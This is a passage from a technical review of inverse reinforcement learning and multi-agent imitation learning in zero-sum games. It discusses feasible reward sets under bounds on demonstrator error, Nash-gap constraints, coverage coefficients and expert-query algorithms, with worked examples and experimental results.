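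Another reply is to replace the logit formula with a better model of human error. Wu and colleagues mention prospect theory, which describes how people distort risks, and cognitive hierarchy theory, which assumes that players differ in how many steps ahead they reason about one another. They expect suboptimal choices to be informative under many such models too, but their proofs cover only the logit formula. The observer would still have to know which model describes the players, and neither theory obviously explains a habit of showing heads.

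## What can be inferred from a bound on how bad the players are?

An observer who uses the logit formula assumes that the players make one particular kind of mistake. A more cautious observer assumes only that each demonstrator's mistakes, whether habitual or random, lose no more than a stated amount of reward. The observer then keeps every reward function under which the losses stay within that bound. This produces a set of candidates instead of a single estimate, and the observer has to know in advance roughly how much the players lose. Researchers have developed this approach mainly for a single decision-maker, but much of it carries over to zero-sum games.

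### Adding weaker experts to an optimal one

*Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) considers an optimal expert alongside several weaker ones. For each weaker expert, the observer knows an upper bound $\xi$ on how much less reward that expert earns than the optimal one, from any starting state. The paper's example is a racing company that can observe professionals, test drivers and newcomers.

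Weaker drivers are useful because they take actions that the best driver never takes. From the best driver's behaviour, we can infer that an unused action is no better than the chosen one, but not how much worse it is. If a test driver always brakes early at one bend and loses at most half a second per lap overall, then braking early there adds at most half a second to the lap.

To make this exact, let $\zeta(s,a)$ be the total reward lost by taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards. The telescoping sum that gave an expert's total loss against an equilibrium opponent works here too, so the bound requires

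$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\zeta(s_t,a_t)\right]\le\xi$$

for every starting state, where the weaker expert chooses the actions. An expert who always takes $a$ in $s$ therefore shows that $\zeta(s,a)\le\xi$. One who takes it 10% of the time shows only that $\zeta(s,a)\le10\xi$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the optimal expert alone allows $\zeta$ to be as large as 10. A bound of $\xi=0.5$ reduces that to 0.5 in the first case and 5 in the second.

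A weaker expert adds no information if it behaves exactly like the best one, or if the bound on how badly it plays is very loose. Poiani and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, estimating the smaller set of rewards takes at least as much data as estimating the original set. It can take much more if the weaker experts rarely use some actions.

### Doing without an optimal expert

An observer of a difficult game may have no optimal expert to learn from, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not require one. It describes demonstrator $k$ by an occupancy measure $d_k(s,a)$, the share of discounted time that the demonstrator spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. The demonstrator's average reward per step is then linear in the reward $r$, because it equals $r\cdot d_k$, the sum of $r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a)$ over all states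 and actions.

A reward $r$ stays in the feasible set if some function $v$ of the state satisfies two kinds of linear inequality:

$$v(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\quad\text{for every }s\text{ and }a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)\,v(s)-r\cdot d_k\le\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every demonstrator }k,$$

where $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The first line makes $v$ at least as large as the best possible value from every state. The second line then ensures that demonstrator $k$ falls short of the best possible average by no more than the declared bound $\epsilon_k$. Kim and colleagues also require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, since otherwise shrinking the reward would satisfy any bound.

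Each new demonstrator adds an inequality, so the set of possible rewards can only shrink or stay the same. It shrinks exactly when some reward in the set would make the new demonstrator lose more than their declared bound. A demonstrator who tries new actions is particularly useful. Suppose the earlier demonstrators used $n$ different state-action pairs, and a new one spends a share $\alpha$ of the time on other pairs. A reward of $1/n$ for each old pair and zero elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators perfect, but makes the new one lose $\alpha/n$. If the new demonstrator's bound is smaller than $\alpha/n$, this reward is ruled out.

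### How close does the set come to the right rewards?

Kim and colleagues compare the surviving rewards with those that make the truly optimal policy optimal. They measure the mismatch as the largest loss this policy, with occupancy $d^*$, would have under any surviving reward. Both of their theorems assume that the declared bounds are large enough to keep the rewards the observer wants to recover.

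The first theorem depends on closeness. If some mixture of the demonstrators has occupancy $d$ and average bound $\epsilon$, the mismatch is at most

$$\lVert d-d^*\rVert_1+\epsilon.$$

This holds because the mixture loses at most $\epsilon$ under any surviving reward, and moving from the mixture to the optimal policy changes the average reward by at most the distance between them. If nobody comes close to optimal play, the theorem gives little information.

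The second theorem depends on coverage. Take any wrong reward $\tilde r$, meaning one under which the optimal policy loses more than $\delta$. The theorem requires a demonstrator $k$ and a reference reward $r'$, under which $d^*$ is optimal, that satisfy two conditions:

- under $r'$, the demonstrator's loss is at most $\epsilon_k$ and at least $\epsilon_k-\delta$;
- the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator is larger under $\tilde r$ than under $r'$.

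The demonstrator's loss under $\tilde r$ is the optimal policy's loss, which exceeds $\delta$, plus the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator, which exceeds $\epsilon_k-\delta$. The total exceeds $\epsilon_k$, so $\tilde r$ is ruled out. If for each wrong reward there is a demonstrator that rules it out in this way, the mismatch is at most $\delta$.

A small example shows why coverage helps. Two drivers start each day at one of two crossroads, with equal probability, and choose between a shortcut and the main road. Each shortcut is better by 0.1, but driver A knows only the first and driver B only the second. Each driver therefore loses 0.05 on average, and the observer declares this as the bound. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the observer sees only driver A, the second shortcut could be worse than the main road by as much as 1, and someone who took both shortcuts could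 lose up to 0.55 on average. If the observer also sees driver B, this largest possible loss falls to 0.1. The closeness theorem gives a bound of 1.05 here, although the loss can never exceed 1.

The remaining rewards include the true ones with their signs reversed, which make each shortcut worse by 0.1. Each driver takes one shortcut and one main road, so the loss is 0.05 under both the true and the reversed rewards. A driver who took both shortcuts 80% of the time, with a declared loss of 0.02, would rule out the reversed rewards, because that driver would lose 0.08 under them.

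The coverage theorem's conditions are harder to satisfy than its description suggests. Under a reward for a single action that the optimal policy never takes, the optimal policy earns nothing. No demonstrator can earn less, so the optimal policy has no lead over any demonstrator and the second condition fails. The theorem therefore applies only if $\delta$ is at least the most that any policy could earn from such a reward. In a problem with one state, that is 1, the largest possible mismatch. The crossroads example shows that coverage can help even where the theorem does not apply.

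Exact recovery also requires more than coverage. If every declared bound is above zero, a constant reward satisfies them all, because nobody loses anything under it, and it still does after a small amount of any wrong reward is added. Even a mismatch of zero would leave the constant reward in the set, because the optimal policy is also optimal under it. To choose a useful reward, Kim and colleagues pick the one under which the average demonstrator outperforms a policy known to be bad, such as random behaviour, by the most.

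### Where likelihoods and rankings go wrong

Kim and colleagues compare their method with two older approaches. The first, maximum-entropy IRL, is the single-player counterpart of the quantal response methods. It assumes that demonstrators follow the logit formula and finds the reward that makes their choices most probable. The second approach compares recordings of different quality. T-REX uses recordings that someone has ranked and fits a reward that gives the better recording in each pair a higher total. D-REX produces the ranking automatically by training a copy of the demonstrator and adding noise to it.

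For each approach, Kim and colleagues construct data on which the estimated reward stays wrong by a fixed amount, even though the closeness theorem guarantees their own method an arbitrarily small mismatch. The maximum-entropy example has one state and two actions. One good demonstrator nearly always takes the better action, while many bad ones always take the worse. The observer declares a small bound for the good demonstrator and a bound of 1 for the bad ones. A bound of 1 permits any behaviour, so the bad demonstrators have no effect on the feasible set, but each of them changes the likelihood. If the observer assumes a temperature of 0.1 for the good demonstrator and 1 for the others, then by the formula in the proof, 27 bad demonstrators are enough to make the estimate favour the worse action by at least 0.5, where 1 is the largest possible difference.

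This proof assumes that the observer fixes the temperatures in advance, so it does not cover methods that estimate each demonstrator's skill from the data, such as the one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024).

The ranking example has three actions. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two almost always take the second-best, and a fourth always takes the worst. The observer ranks each of the first three above the fourth but does not compare the first three with one another. If the middle two take the second-best action 95% of the time and the best one otherwise, the fitted reward goes entirely to the second-best action. The missing comparisons cause this error. If the observer also ranks the first demonstrator above the middle two, the fitted reward goes entirely to the best action. The example also favors the feasible-set method by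 including a perfect demonstrator with a declared bound of zero.

### Tests on a grid and a language model

The first experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals, each of which moves the traveller from an entrance to an exit. Each demonstrator knew about some of the portals and walked to the goal as if the others did not exist. In one version, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, who knew them all and was perfect. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one portal, and no two knew the same one. Every demonstrator contributed 100 runs of 40 steps, and the declared bound was 0.1. The table gives the average loss of the optimal policy under the inferred reward, over 20 random maps.

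| Demonstrators | Method | One demonstrator | All 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The second version is more impressive because the feasible-set method improved almost tenfold even though no demonstrator ever became good. However, a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure. The rule for choosing a reward is meant to avoid constant rewards, but Kim and colleagues do not report how well a policy trained on the inferred reward would perform under the true one.

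In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution was a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of the five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. They then checked how often the model scored a correct solution above one with a single wrong tool name. The feasible-set method succeeded 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues attribute this to fitting the reward to pooled data from demonstrators who were all suboptimal. The comparison is not quite even, because only the feasible-set method also received an example of a bad solution, in which every tool was "unknown".

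### The same idea with two opponents

In a zero-sum game, the Nash gap is the natural quantity to bound. Let $f^E$ and $g^E$ be the two demonstrated policies, and let the observer keep every reward that satisfies

$$\max_{f'}v(f',g^E;R)-\min_{g'}v(f^E,g';R)\le\epsilon.$$

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this inequality to define an approximate Nash equilibrium. The observer therefore assumes that the players play an approximate equilibrium of the unknown game.

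The Nash gap of fixed policies is convex in $R$, so the set of rewards that satisfy the bound is also convex. Any weighted average of two rewards in the set also satisfies the bound.

Each half of the gap is a single-agent problem, so Kim and colleagues' inequalities carry over with one value function for each player's best response. A reward survives if functions $U$ and $W$ of the state satisfy

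$$U(s)\ge\sum_b g^E(b\mid s)\Big[R(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,U(s')\Big]\quad\text{for every }s\text{ and }a,$$

$$W(s)\le\sum_a f^E(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,W(s')\Big]\quad\text{for every }s\text{ and }b,$$

$$\sum_s\mu(s)\,\big[U(s)-W(s)\big]\le\epsilon.$$

$U$ is at least what the best opponent of $g^E$ would win, and $W$ is at most what $f^E$ would get against its best opponent. The observer does not have to compute an equilibrium, which was the slowest part of Wang and Klabjan's algorithm. Setting $\epsilon=0$ recovers the decoupled inequalities for perfect players. A positive $\epsilon$ allows small violations of these inequalities, provided their total over the whole game is also small.

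Bounding the players' combined loss is better than bounding each player's loss separately. The game value $v^*(R)$ is not linear in $R$, so bounding one player's loss relative to it can produce a nonconvex set of rewards. The observer could instead bound what each player would gain by responding better to the other's actual policy, but then an equilibrium player who fails to exploit a weak opponent would appear to be making mistakes.

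### What the observer has to supply

The inequalities contain both players' action probabilities in every state, so the observer must know both complete policies, as in the decoupled methods. A record like the one from the chasing game leaves many of these probabilities unknown.

The observer must also fix the reward's scale, because shrinking a reward shrinks its Nash gap and the zero reward satisfies any bound. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which would exclude the zero reward but not constant or nearly constant rewards.

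A comparison with a weak player works better. Suppose the observer is confident that the maximising demonstrator does better against $g^E$ than a random player $f^0$ would. The observer can then require

$$v(f^E,g^E;R)-v(f^0,g^E;R)=1.$$

This condition is linear, so the set stays convex. The condition excludes constant rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. It also makes the bound easier to interpret, since $\epsilon=0.5$ means that opponents could exploit the two players by at most half of what the maximising player gains over random play. The condition is useless in matching pennies against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, because no strategy does better than random play there.

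### Players who always choose rock

Wang and Klabjan's objective $J$ cannot detect a habit of always playing rock, because an equilibrium opponent does not exploit it. The Nash gap detects it, but that does not always help the observer. The table compares four sets of payoffs, each scaled so that the largest payoff is 1. In the last set, rock beats both paper and scissors. The moderate players choose rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each.

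| Payoffs | $J$, always rock | Nash gap, always rock | $J$, 40% rock | Nash gap, 40% rock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Winner and loser reversed | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Double stakes for rock against scissors | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Rock beats everything | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

If the players always choose rock, the bound must be at least 2 to keep the true payoffs. But no payoffs between −1 and 1 give these players a gap larger than 2, so such a bound excludes nothing. Any smaller bound excludes the true payoffs and keeps the payoffs under which rock beats everything. The objective $J$ at least treats all four as equally good.

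A bound is more useful when the demonstrations come from the moderate players. A limit of 0.2 keeps the true payoffs and excludes the last two rows, whereas $J$ cannot distinguish the third row from the true payoffs. Neither the limit nor $J$ excludes the reversed payoffs.

In games where equilibrium players avoid some actions, the Nash gap can separate the candidates more clearly than $J$. In the up-and-left game, the careless experts had a $J$ of 0.5 under the true payoffs and 1.1 under the reversed ones, while their Nash gaps were 0.5 and 2.8. If the scale was fixed, an observer who allowed a loss of 1.2 could reject the reversed payoffs using the Nash gap but not using $J$.

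### Published counterparts

The closest published version of this set is in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, which covers one-round games. It studies all the zero-sum payoffs between −1 and 1 for which neither observed player could gain more than $\alpha$ by deviating. The set is much easier to learn if $\alpha$ is positive. Suppose play is an exact equilibrium and one player always chooses the same action. The other actions may then be worse by any amount. But if that player chooses one of them once in a million rounds, it has to be exactly as good, so the set changes abruptly because of an event the observer will probably never see. When $\alpha$ is zero and such probabilities have no lower limit, no finite amount of data is enough in the worst case. For positive $\alpha$, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$. The paper does not show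 that the set is close to the true payoffs.

Goktas and colleagues minimise the quantity that the Nash-gap set bounds. They also define approximate solutions, under which no player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, but $\varepsilon$ measures the accuracy of the computation and doesn't allow for mistakes by the observed players, who are at an exact equilibrium. They do not try to identify the true payoffs, which they say is impossible unless each equilibrium corresponds to only one set of payoffs. For players who always choose rock, minimising the gap would favour payoffs under which rock beats everything.

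Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) avoid choosing a reward in *Computational Rationalization*, which extends their 2011 work. They assume that the payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights, and predict behaviour that has no more regret (possible gain from deviating) than the observed behaviour under any choice of weights. Many predictions may satisfy this condition, so they choose the most random one.

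In two-player games with a constant total payoff, which include zero-sum games, if neither observed player could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, then provably neither predicted player could gain more than $2\varepsilon$. The observer does not need to know $\varepsilon$ or the payoffs to make this prediction.

How far the prediction can improve on the demonstrations depends on the features. Suppose the observer knows the rules of rock-paper-scissors but not the size or sign of the stakes. If both players always choose rock, playing all three moves with equal probability has less regret whatever the stakes are, so the method predicts that. If each payoff could instead be anything, rock might beat everything. Always playing rock would then have no regret and any other prediction would have some, so the method has to predict that both players always choose rock.

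No recovery theorem like those of Kim and colleagues seems to exist for zero-sum stochastic games. A closeness bound is easy to derive for one round. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, replacing $g^E$ by the true equilibrium policy $g^*$ changes any opponent's winnings by at most $\lVert g^*-g^E\rVert_1$. The same reasoning applies to $f^E$, so under every surviving reward

$$\mathrm{Gap}(f^*,g^*;R)\le\epsilon+\lVert f^*-f^E\rVert_1+\lVert g^*-g^E\rVert_1.$$

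For the players who choose rock 40% of the time, the right-hand side is about 0.47, compared with a maximum gap of 2. Small differences in policy can accumulate over many steps, and the same argument then multiplies the largest difference in any state by up to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 100 when $\gamma=0.9$. A more useful theorem would give conditions under which several pairs of players, all far from equilibrium, jointly determine the reward.

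### When the declared bound is wrong

A bound that is too large keeps the true reward along with more wrong ones, while one that is too small excludes the true reward, and the observer may not notice. Suppose again that one player in matching pennies shows heads 60% of the time and the other does so 50% of the time, so the true Nash gap is 0.2. The observer's initial best guess at the payoffs is correct, and the observer then moves to the nearest payoffs that satisfy the declared bound. The table shows the inferred ratio of the stakes when the first player shows tails to the stakes when that player shows heads, how the observer would then play in the first player's position, and how much an alert opponent could win.

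| Declared bound | Inferred ratio of stakes | Observer shows heads | Possible loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 1.35 | 57% | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 1.22 | 55% | 0.10 |
| 0.20 or more | 1.00 | 50% | 0 |

The first row shows the result of assuming equilibrium play. A bound half the correct size still removes about half of the error caused by that assumption. With a bound of 0.2 or more, the observer keeps the original guess, which is correct here only because the example assumes it is.

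Poiani and colleagues derive bounds from other knowledge about the experts, but these bounds can be very loose. For example, if a weaker expert has the same reward function as the optimal one but uses a discount factor of 0.8 instead of 0.9, the formula gives a bound of 10, the largest loss possible with rewards between 0 and 1.

Another of their formulas gives a bound that is too small, because one mistake can have lasting effects. It limits the loss to $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ for an expert whose action probabilities differ from the optimal expert's by a total of at most $\varepsilon$ in each state. Suppose a player earns 1 per step until the first mistake and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, a perfect player earns 10, while one who errs 10% of the time earns about 5.3. Here $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, so the formula allows a loss of at most 2, but the actual loss is about 4.7.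 An observer who used this bound would exclude the true reward.

When no bound is available, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a loose one and tightening it while checking how well the learned reward performs on held-out data and how badly it violates the constraints. If constant rewards are allowed, the observer can't tell from the constraints alone that a bound is too tight, because constant rewards satisfy any bound. If the observer excludes them, there may be a smallest bound that some reward can satisfy, but the players' true losses can be much larger. For the players who always choose rock, some payoffs satisfy a bound of zero, although the true gap is 2.

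## What follows from states the demonstrators never visited?

A record of play covers only the states that the players reached. With one decision-maker, the missing states matter little, because someone who starts where the expert started and copies the expert exactly never leaves the states the expert visits. In a game, an opponent can steer play into other states, including ones that no competent player would enter.

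Researchers have studied this problem mainly in imitation learning, which copies the experts' policies without having to recover their true reward. Some of their results show limits on what any method can do with a fixed set of demonstrations, including methods that first infer a reward and then compute a policy from it.

### Matching the experts' results

Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, distinguish two gaps that copied policies should keep small. The value gap is how much less a player earns when everyone follows the copies than when everyone follows the experts' policies. The regret gap is how much more a player could gain by deviating from the copies than by deviating from the experts' policies. In their example of a route-planning app, a small value gap is enough if drivers follow the directions blindly, but the regret gap must also be small if drivers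 would take a faster route when they saw one.

With one decision-maker, the two gaps are equal. A policy's regret is the optimal value minus its own value, because the best deviation is to switch to an optimal policy. The copy's regret minus the expert's regret is therefore the expert's value minus the copy's value.

A game adds another term. Let $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ be copies of the experts' policies $f^E$ and $g^E$. In a zero-sum game, if the maximising player deviates from $\hat f$ to $f'$, Tang and colleagues' decomposition of the gain becomes

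$$v(f',\hat g)-v(\hat f,\hat g)=\big[v(f',\hat g)-v(f',g^E)\big]+\big[v(f',g^E)-v(f^E,g^E)\big]+\big[v(f^E,g^E)-v(\hat f,\hat g)\big].$$

The last bracket is the maximising player's value gap. The middle bracket is never positive if the experts are at an equilibrium. The first bracket depends on how $\hat g$ differs from $g^E$ in the states that $f'$ reaches, and the demonstrations may contain none of those states.

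Tang and colleagues show how large this effect can be in a game of $H$ steps with two players who share the same reward. The experts follow a path that gives no reward. Player 1 could leave it on the first move and reach a state the experts never visit, where the experts would choose actions that prevent player 1 from reaching a rewarding path alone. The copy matches the experts exactly in every recorded state but chooses different actions in the unvisited one. Player 1 can then deviate twice and collect a reward of 1 per step for $H-2$ steps, so the regret gap is $H-2$ although the value gap is zero. This deviation helps both players because they share a reward, whereas in a zero-sum game player 2 would lose what player 1 gained.

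Using IRL to match the experts does not remove the problem. Tang and colleagues analyse a joint version of IRL, which repeatedly finds a reward under which the experts outperform the copy and then retrains the copy on it. In single-agent problems, this kind of method has a better guarantee than direct copying, because its value gap grows in proportion to the number of steps rather than to its square. For the regret gap, both methods have the same worst-case bound, which is proportional to $1/\beta$ if the experts spend at least a share $\beta$ of their time in every state. A state that the experts visit 0.1% of the time can thus multiply the error by 1,000.

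*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves that if the experts visit every state, matching their state-action frequencies exactly gives a Nash gap of zero. Even then, matching only the state frequencies is not enough. In the paper's example, where rewards depend on the players' moves, the experts earn an average of 2/3 per step, while another pair of policies visits each state equally often but earns −1. That pair's Nash gap is at least $(5/3)/(1-\gamma)$, or 16.7 when $\gamma=0.9$.

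They also identify an exception for games in which each expert's policy is the best one whatever the other player does. In these games, a best response to a copied policy is the opposing expert's policy, which mostly leads to recorded states, so small copying errors in those states imply a small Nash gap. Most interesting zero-sum games, including matching pennies, have no such policies.

### How far a deviating player can leave the data

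Let $d^{f,g}(s)$ be the share of discounted time that the game spends in state $s$ under policies $f$ and $g$. Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient,

$$\mathcal C(\hat f,\hat g)=\max_{f',\,s}\frac{d^{f',g^E}(s)}{d^{f^E,g^E}(s)}+\max_{g',\,s}\frac{d^{f^E,g'}(s)}{d^{f^E,g^E}(s)},$$

where $f'$ can be any best response to $\hat g$, and $g'$ any best response to $\hat f$. If a deviating player would spend 20% of the time in a state that takes up 1% of the experts' time, the ratio for that state is 20. If the experts never visit the state, the ratio is infinite.

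For equilibrium experts and copies based on observed action frequencies, they prove that the Nash gap is, with high probability, at most a constant and a logarithmic factor times

$$\frac{\mathcal C(\hat f,\hat g)}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{SA}{N}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the larger of the two players' numbers of actions, and $N$ is the number of recorded games. The proof bounds the first bracket in the decomposition above. The bracket depends on copying errors in the states that $f'$ visits, while the data measure errors in the states that the experts visit. The largest ratio between the two frequencies converts one into the other. Doubling the coefficient therefore quadruples the number of games needed for the same guarantee.

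When the coefficient is infinite, no method that uses only a fixed set of demonstrations can succeed in general. For any such method, Freihaut and colleagues construct a zero-sum game in which the expected Nash gap is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$, even with unlimited data. With rewards between −1 and 1, this is half the largest possible gap.

The result holds even if the learner knows all the transition probabilities. In the example by Tang and colleagues, this knowledge would help because the learner could choose actions that lead back to familiar states. In the newer construction, each pair of actions at a critical point leads to a different state, and knowing where an action leads doesn't reveal what the experts would do afterward.

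Copying may work poorly even if each expert's policy is the only best response to the other's. A copy can differ from the expert in unrecorded states however much data there is, so a deviation that would fail against the expert may succeed against the copy. Freihaut and colleagues expected copying to work well under this condition, arguing that with unlimited data the coefficient would approach its value for players who deviate against the experts themselves, and that those players would stay in recorded states.

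### A game with three states

Later in 2025, Freihaut and colleagues showed this with a game of only three states. Both players start in the first state, where the minimising player alone decides what happens next. One action leads to the second state, which pays nothing, and the other leads to the third. In the version they used for experiments, the players in the third state choose from these payoffs to the maximising player:

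| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 1 |
| Bottom | 0 | −12 |

1. In the third state, an expert maximising player chooses Top and wins 1 whatever the opponent does.
2. The minimising player therefore does better to enter the second state and pay nothing. Equilibrium experts always do this, so the third state never appears in their games.
3. A copier has no data about the third state and chooses Top and Bottom with equal probability there.
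4. An opponent who knows this enters the third state and chooses Right. The copier's average payoff is $0.5\times1+0.5\times(-12)=-5.5$.

Entering the third state would be a mistake against an expert, so best responses to the experts stay in recorded states and the coefficient for those deviations is finite. Freihaut and colleagues therefore define $\mathcal C_{\max}$, which allows for best responses to any policy. Here $\mathcal C_{\max}$ is infinite, correctly indicating that copying will fail.

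The experiment varied how often the data showed experts acting in the third state. If the state appears in a fraction $\rho$ of the games, then $\mathcal C_{\max}=1/\rho$, and the learner waits an average of $1/\rho$ games to see it. One example is enough to learn that the expert chooses Top. When $\rho=0.25$, the average wait is four games, and the expected loss after ten games is $5.5\times0.75^{10}\approx0.31$. When $\rho=0$, the loss stays at 5.5 because the learner never sees the state.

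The proof uses a harder version, in which the players in the third state play matching pennies with a small bonus when both show heads. The bonus is either $\epsilon$ or $2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.25$, the equilibrium player shows heads 47.1% of the time for the smaller bonus and 44.4% for the larger. Telling these apart takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ visits to the third state, so any method needs on the order of $\mathcal C_{\max}/\epsilon^2$ recorded games to guarantee a Nash gap of about $\epsilon$. Copying needs at most about $\mathcal C_{\max}^2/\epsilon^2$, ignoring factors for the size of the game. Copying therefore has the best possible dependence on $\epsilon$, but if the third state appears in 1% of games, the two bounds differ by a factor of 100.

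If the third state never appears and the players repeat the hidden game for the remaining $H-1$ steps, the proof gives a Nash gap of at least $(H-1)/60$, which is only 1 when $H = 61$. This bound is small because the two possible hidden games are so similar. The loss of 5.5 shows that missing data can do much more harm.

Freihaut and colleagues also tested copying on a three-by-three grid, where two players race to a goal and the winner takes 1 from the loser. The players cannot share a square, so there are 72 states. From the chosen start, both need three steps to reach the goal, and the game value is 0. The copied policies' Nash gap stopped shrinking with more data. The gap was smaller when the demonstrations mixed several equilibria, which covered more states, but copying still failed.

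### Asking the experts

These limits do not apply if the learner can visit any reachable state and ask what the experts would do there. The two 2025 papers describe three algorithms that learn this way. The table shows how the number of questions grows as the target Nash gap $\epsilon$ shrinks.

| Algorithm | How it finds states to ask about | Questions grow as | Halving the gap takes |
|---|---|---|---|
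| MAIL-BRO | Asks an outside source for the best response to the copy | $1/\epsilon^4$ | 16 times as many |
| MURMAIL | Trains an opponent to find states where the copy differs most from the expert | $1/\epsilon^8$ | 256 times as many |
| MAIL-WARM | Explores all reachable states before copying | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 4 times as many |

MAIL-BRO's outside source needs access to the true reward, because a best response depends on it. The other two algorithms don't need the true reward. MAIL-WARM holds one expert's policy fixed and trains the other player to reach each state in turn, using an artificial reward of 1 for reaching it. It records what the fixed expert does along the way, repeats this with the players swapped, and copies both experts from the resulting data. Only one player explores at a time, so each search is a single-agent problem. Tang and colleagues' earlier algorithms instead check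 every possible deviation, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of states.

The improvement from $1/\epsilon^8$ to $1/\epsilon^2$ is the best possible in $\epsilon$, because the perturbed matching pennies game requires about $1/\epsilon^2$ questions. The other factors in the guarantee are very large. For a ten-step game with 72 states, four actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, MAIL-WARM's bound is more than $10^{16}$ questions, ignoring constants. The experiments ran on a laptop, so the algorithm evidently needs far fewer in practice. On the grid, both MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM reduced the Nash gap where copying failed, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer questions.

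### Using similar states

The three-state game is difficult partly because the third state resembles none of the recorded ones. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which states share features. In its linear Markov games, if one player follows the expert's policy, the transition probabilities and average rewards are linear functions of features of the state and the other player's action. The paper replaces $\mathcal C_{\max}$ with a coefficient that compares features instead of individual states. An unrecorded state then causes no trouble if its features are similar enough to those in the data.

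The features also have to be detailed enough to describe the game. If every state and action had the same features, the coefficient would be at its lowest, but the learner could not represent a game in which actions matter. On the racing grid, Viano and colleagues compared separate features for each state and action, 80 features based on similarities between states, and features from a linear neural network. With the first two sets, copying fitted the training data perfectly but left a large Nash gap. With the network's features, the gap fell to zero.

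They also trained neural networks to play Connect4, where the first player can always force a win. One network copied a fixed record of perfect play. The other copied a perfect solver's answers in states that an exploring opponent had reached. The table shows how often each network won as first player.

| Opponent | Fixed record | Answers from exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to exploit the network | 0% | 21% |
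| Solver, noise level 1 | 0% | 32% |
| Solver, noise level 2 | 5% | 60% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 21% | 81% |
| Solver, noise level 4 | 40% | 92% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 54% | 97% |

The network trained on the fixed record won only about half its games even against the weakest opponent, whereas a perfect copy would win every game. Exploration helped at every level, but an opponent trained to exploit the network still avoided defeat in 79% of games.

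### From policies to rewards

All these results concern copying experts who play an equilibrium. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* notes that Tang and colleagues' work aims to imitate a policy, not to recover a reward. The conclusions below about rewards and imperfect players are inferences from these results.

In the three-state game, an observer who assumes equilibrium play can infer only that the third state's value to the maximising player is at least 0, since the minimising player avoids it. The observer can't tell which action achieves that value, because swapping the two rows, so that Bottom always wins 1 and Top gets 0 or −12, gives exactly the same demonstrations.

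If the observer chooses Top with probability $p$, a good opponent can limit the observer's expected payoff to $p-12(1-p)$ under the original payoffs and to $(1-p)-12p$ under the swapped ones. The worse of these is highest at $p=0.5$, where both are −5.5. No method can guarantee a smaller loss in both games, whether it copies the experts or infers a reward. An observer who infers the wrong set of payoffs and trusts it completely can lose 12, more than twice as much as the uninformed copier.

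Imperfect players can provide the missing evidence. Suppose the minimising player enters the third state by mistake in 5% of games, and the maximising player always chooses Top there. In 100 games, the observer sees the third state five times on average, and the chance of never seeing it is 0.6%.

An observer can learn a lot about the reward from these few visits. Under the original payoffs, the recorded players' Nash gap is 0.05, the amount the minimising player loses through mistakes. Under the swapped payoffs, the gap would be 12.05, because an opponent could enter the third state every time and win 12 from a player who always chooses Top. An observer who assumes a gap of at most 0.1 can therefore reject the swapped payoffs. With one decision-maker, a rare action counts only in proportion to how often the expert takes it, but in a game a rarely visited state can count as much as one visited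 every time, because the Nash gap allows for an opponent who always goes there.

Mistakes reveal less about the payoffs if the other player also plays poorly in the states they lead to. If the maximising player chose Top and Bottom equally often in the third state, the gap would be 5.55 under both sets of payoffs, so no bound on the gap could distinguish them. Random mistakes also rarely lead far from normal play. Players would reach a position that requires three separate mistakes, each with a probability of 5%, about once in 8,000 games.

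None of the experiments in these papers tests this inference directly, because their demonstrators play equilibria. Wang and Klabjan's chasing game comes closer, but raising the rate of mistakes also made the recorded moves less reliable. A better test would vary how many states the players reach through mistakes while keeping them equally skilled within each state. It would then measure how exploitable the recovered policies are under the true reward.

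### How reward errors become exploitable play

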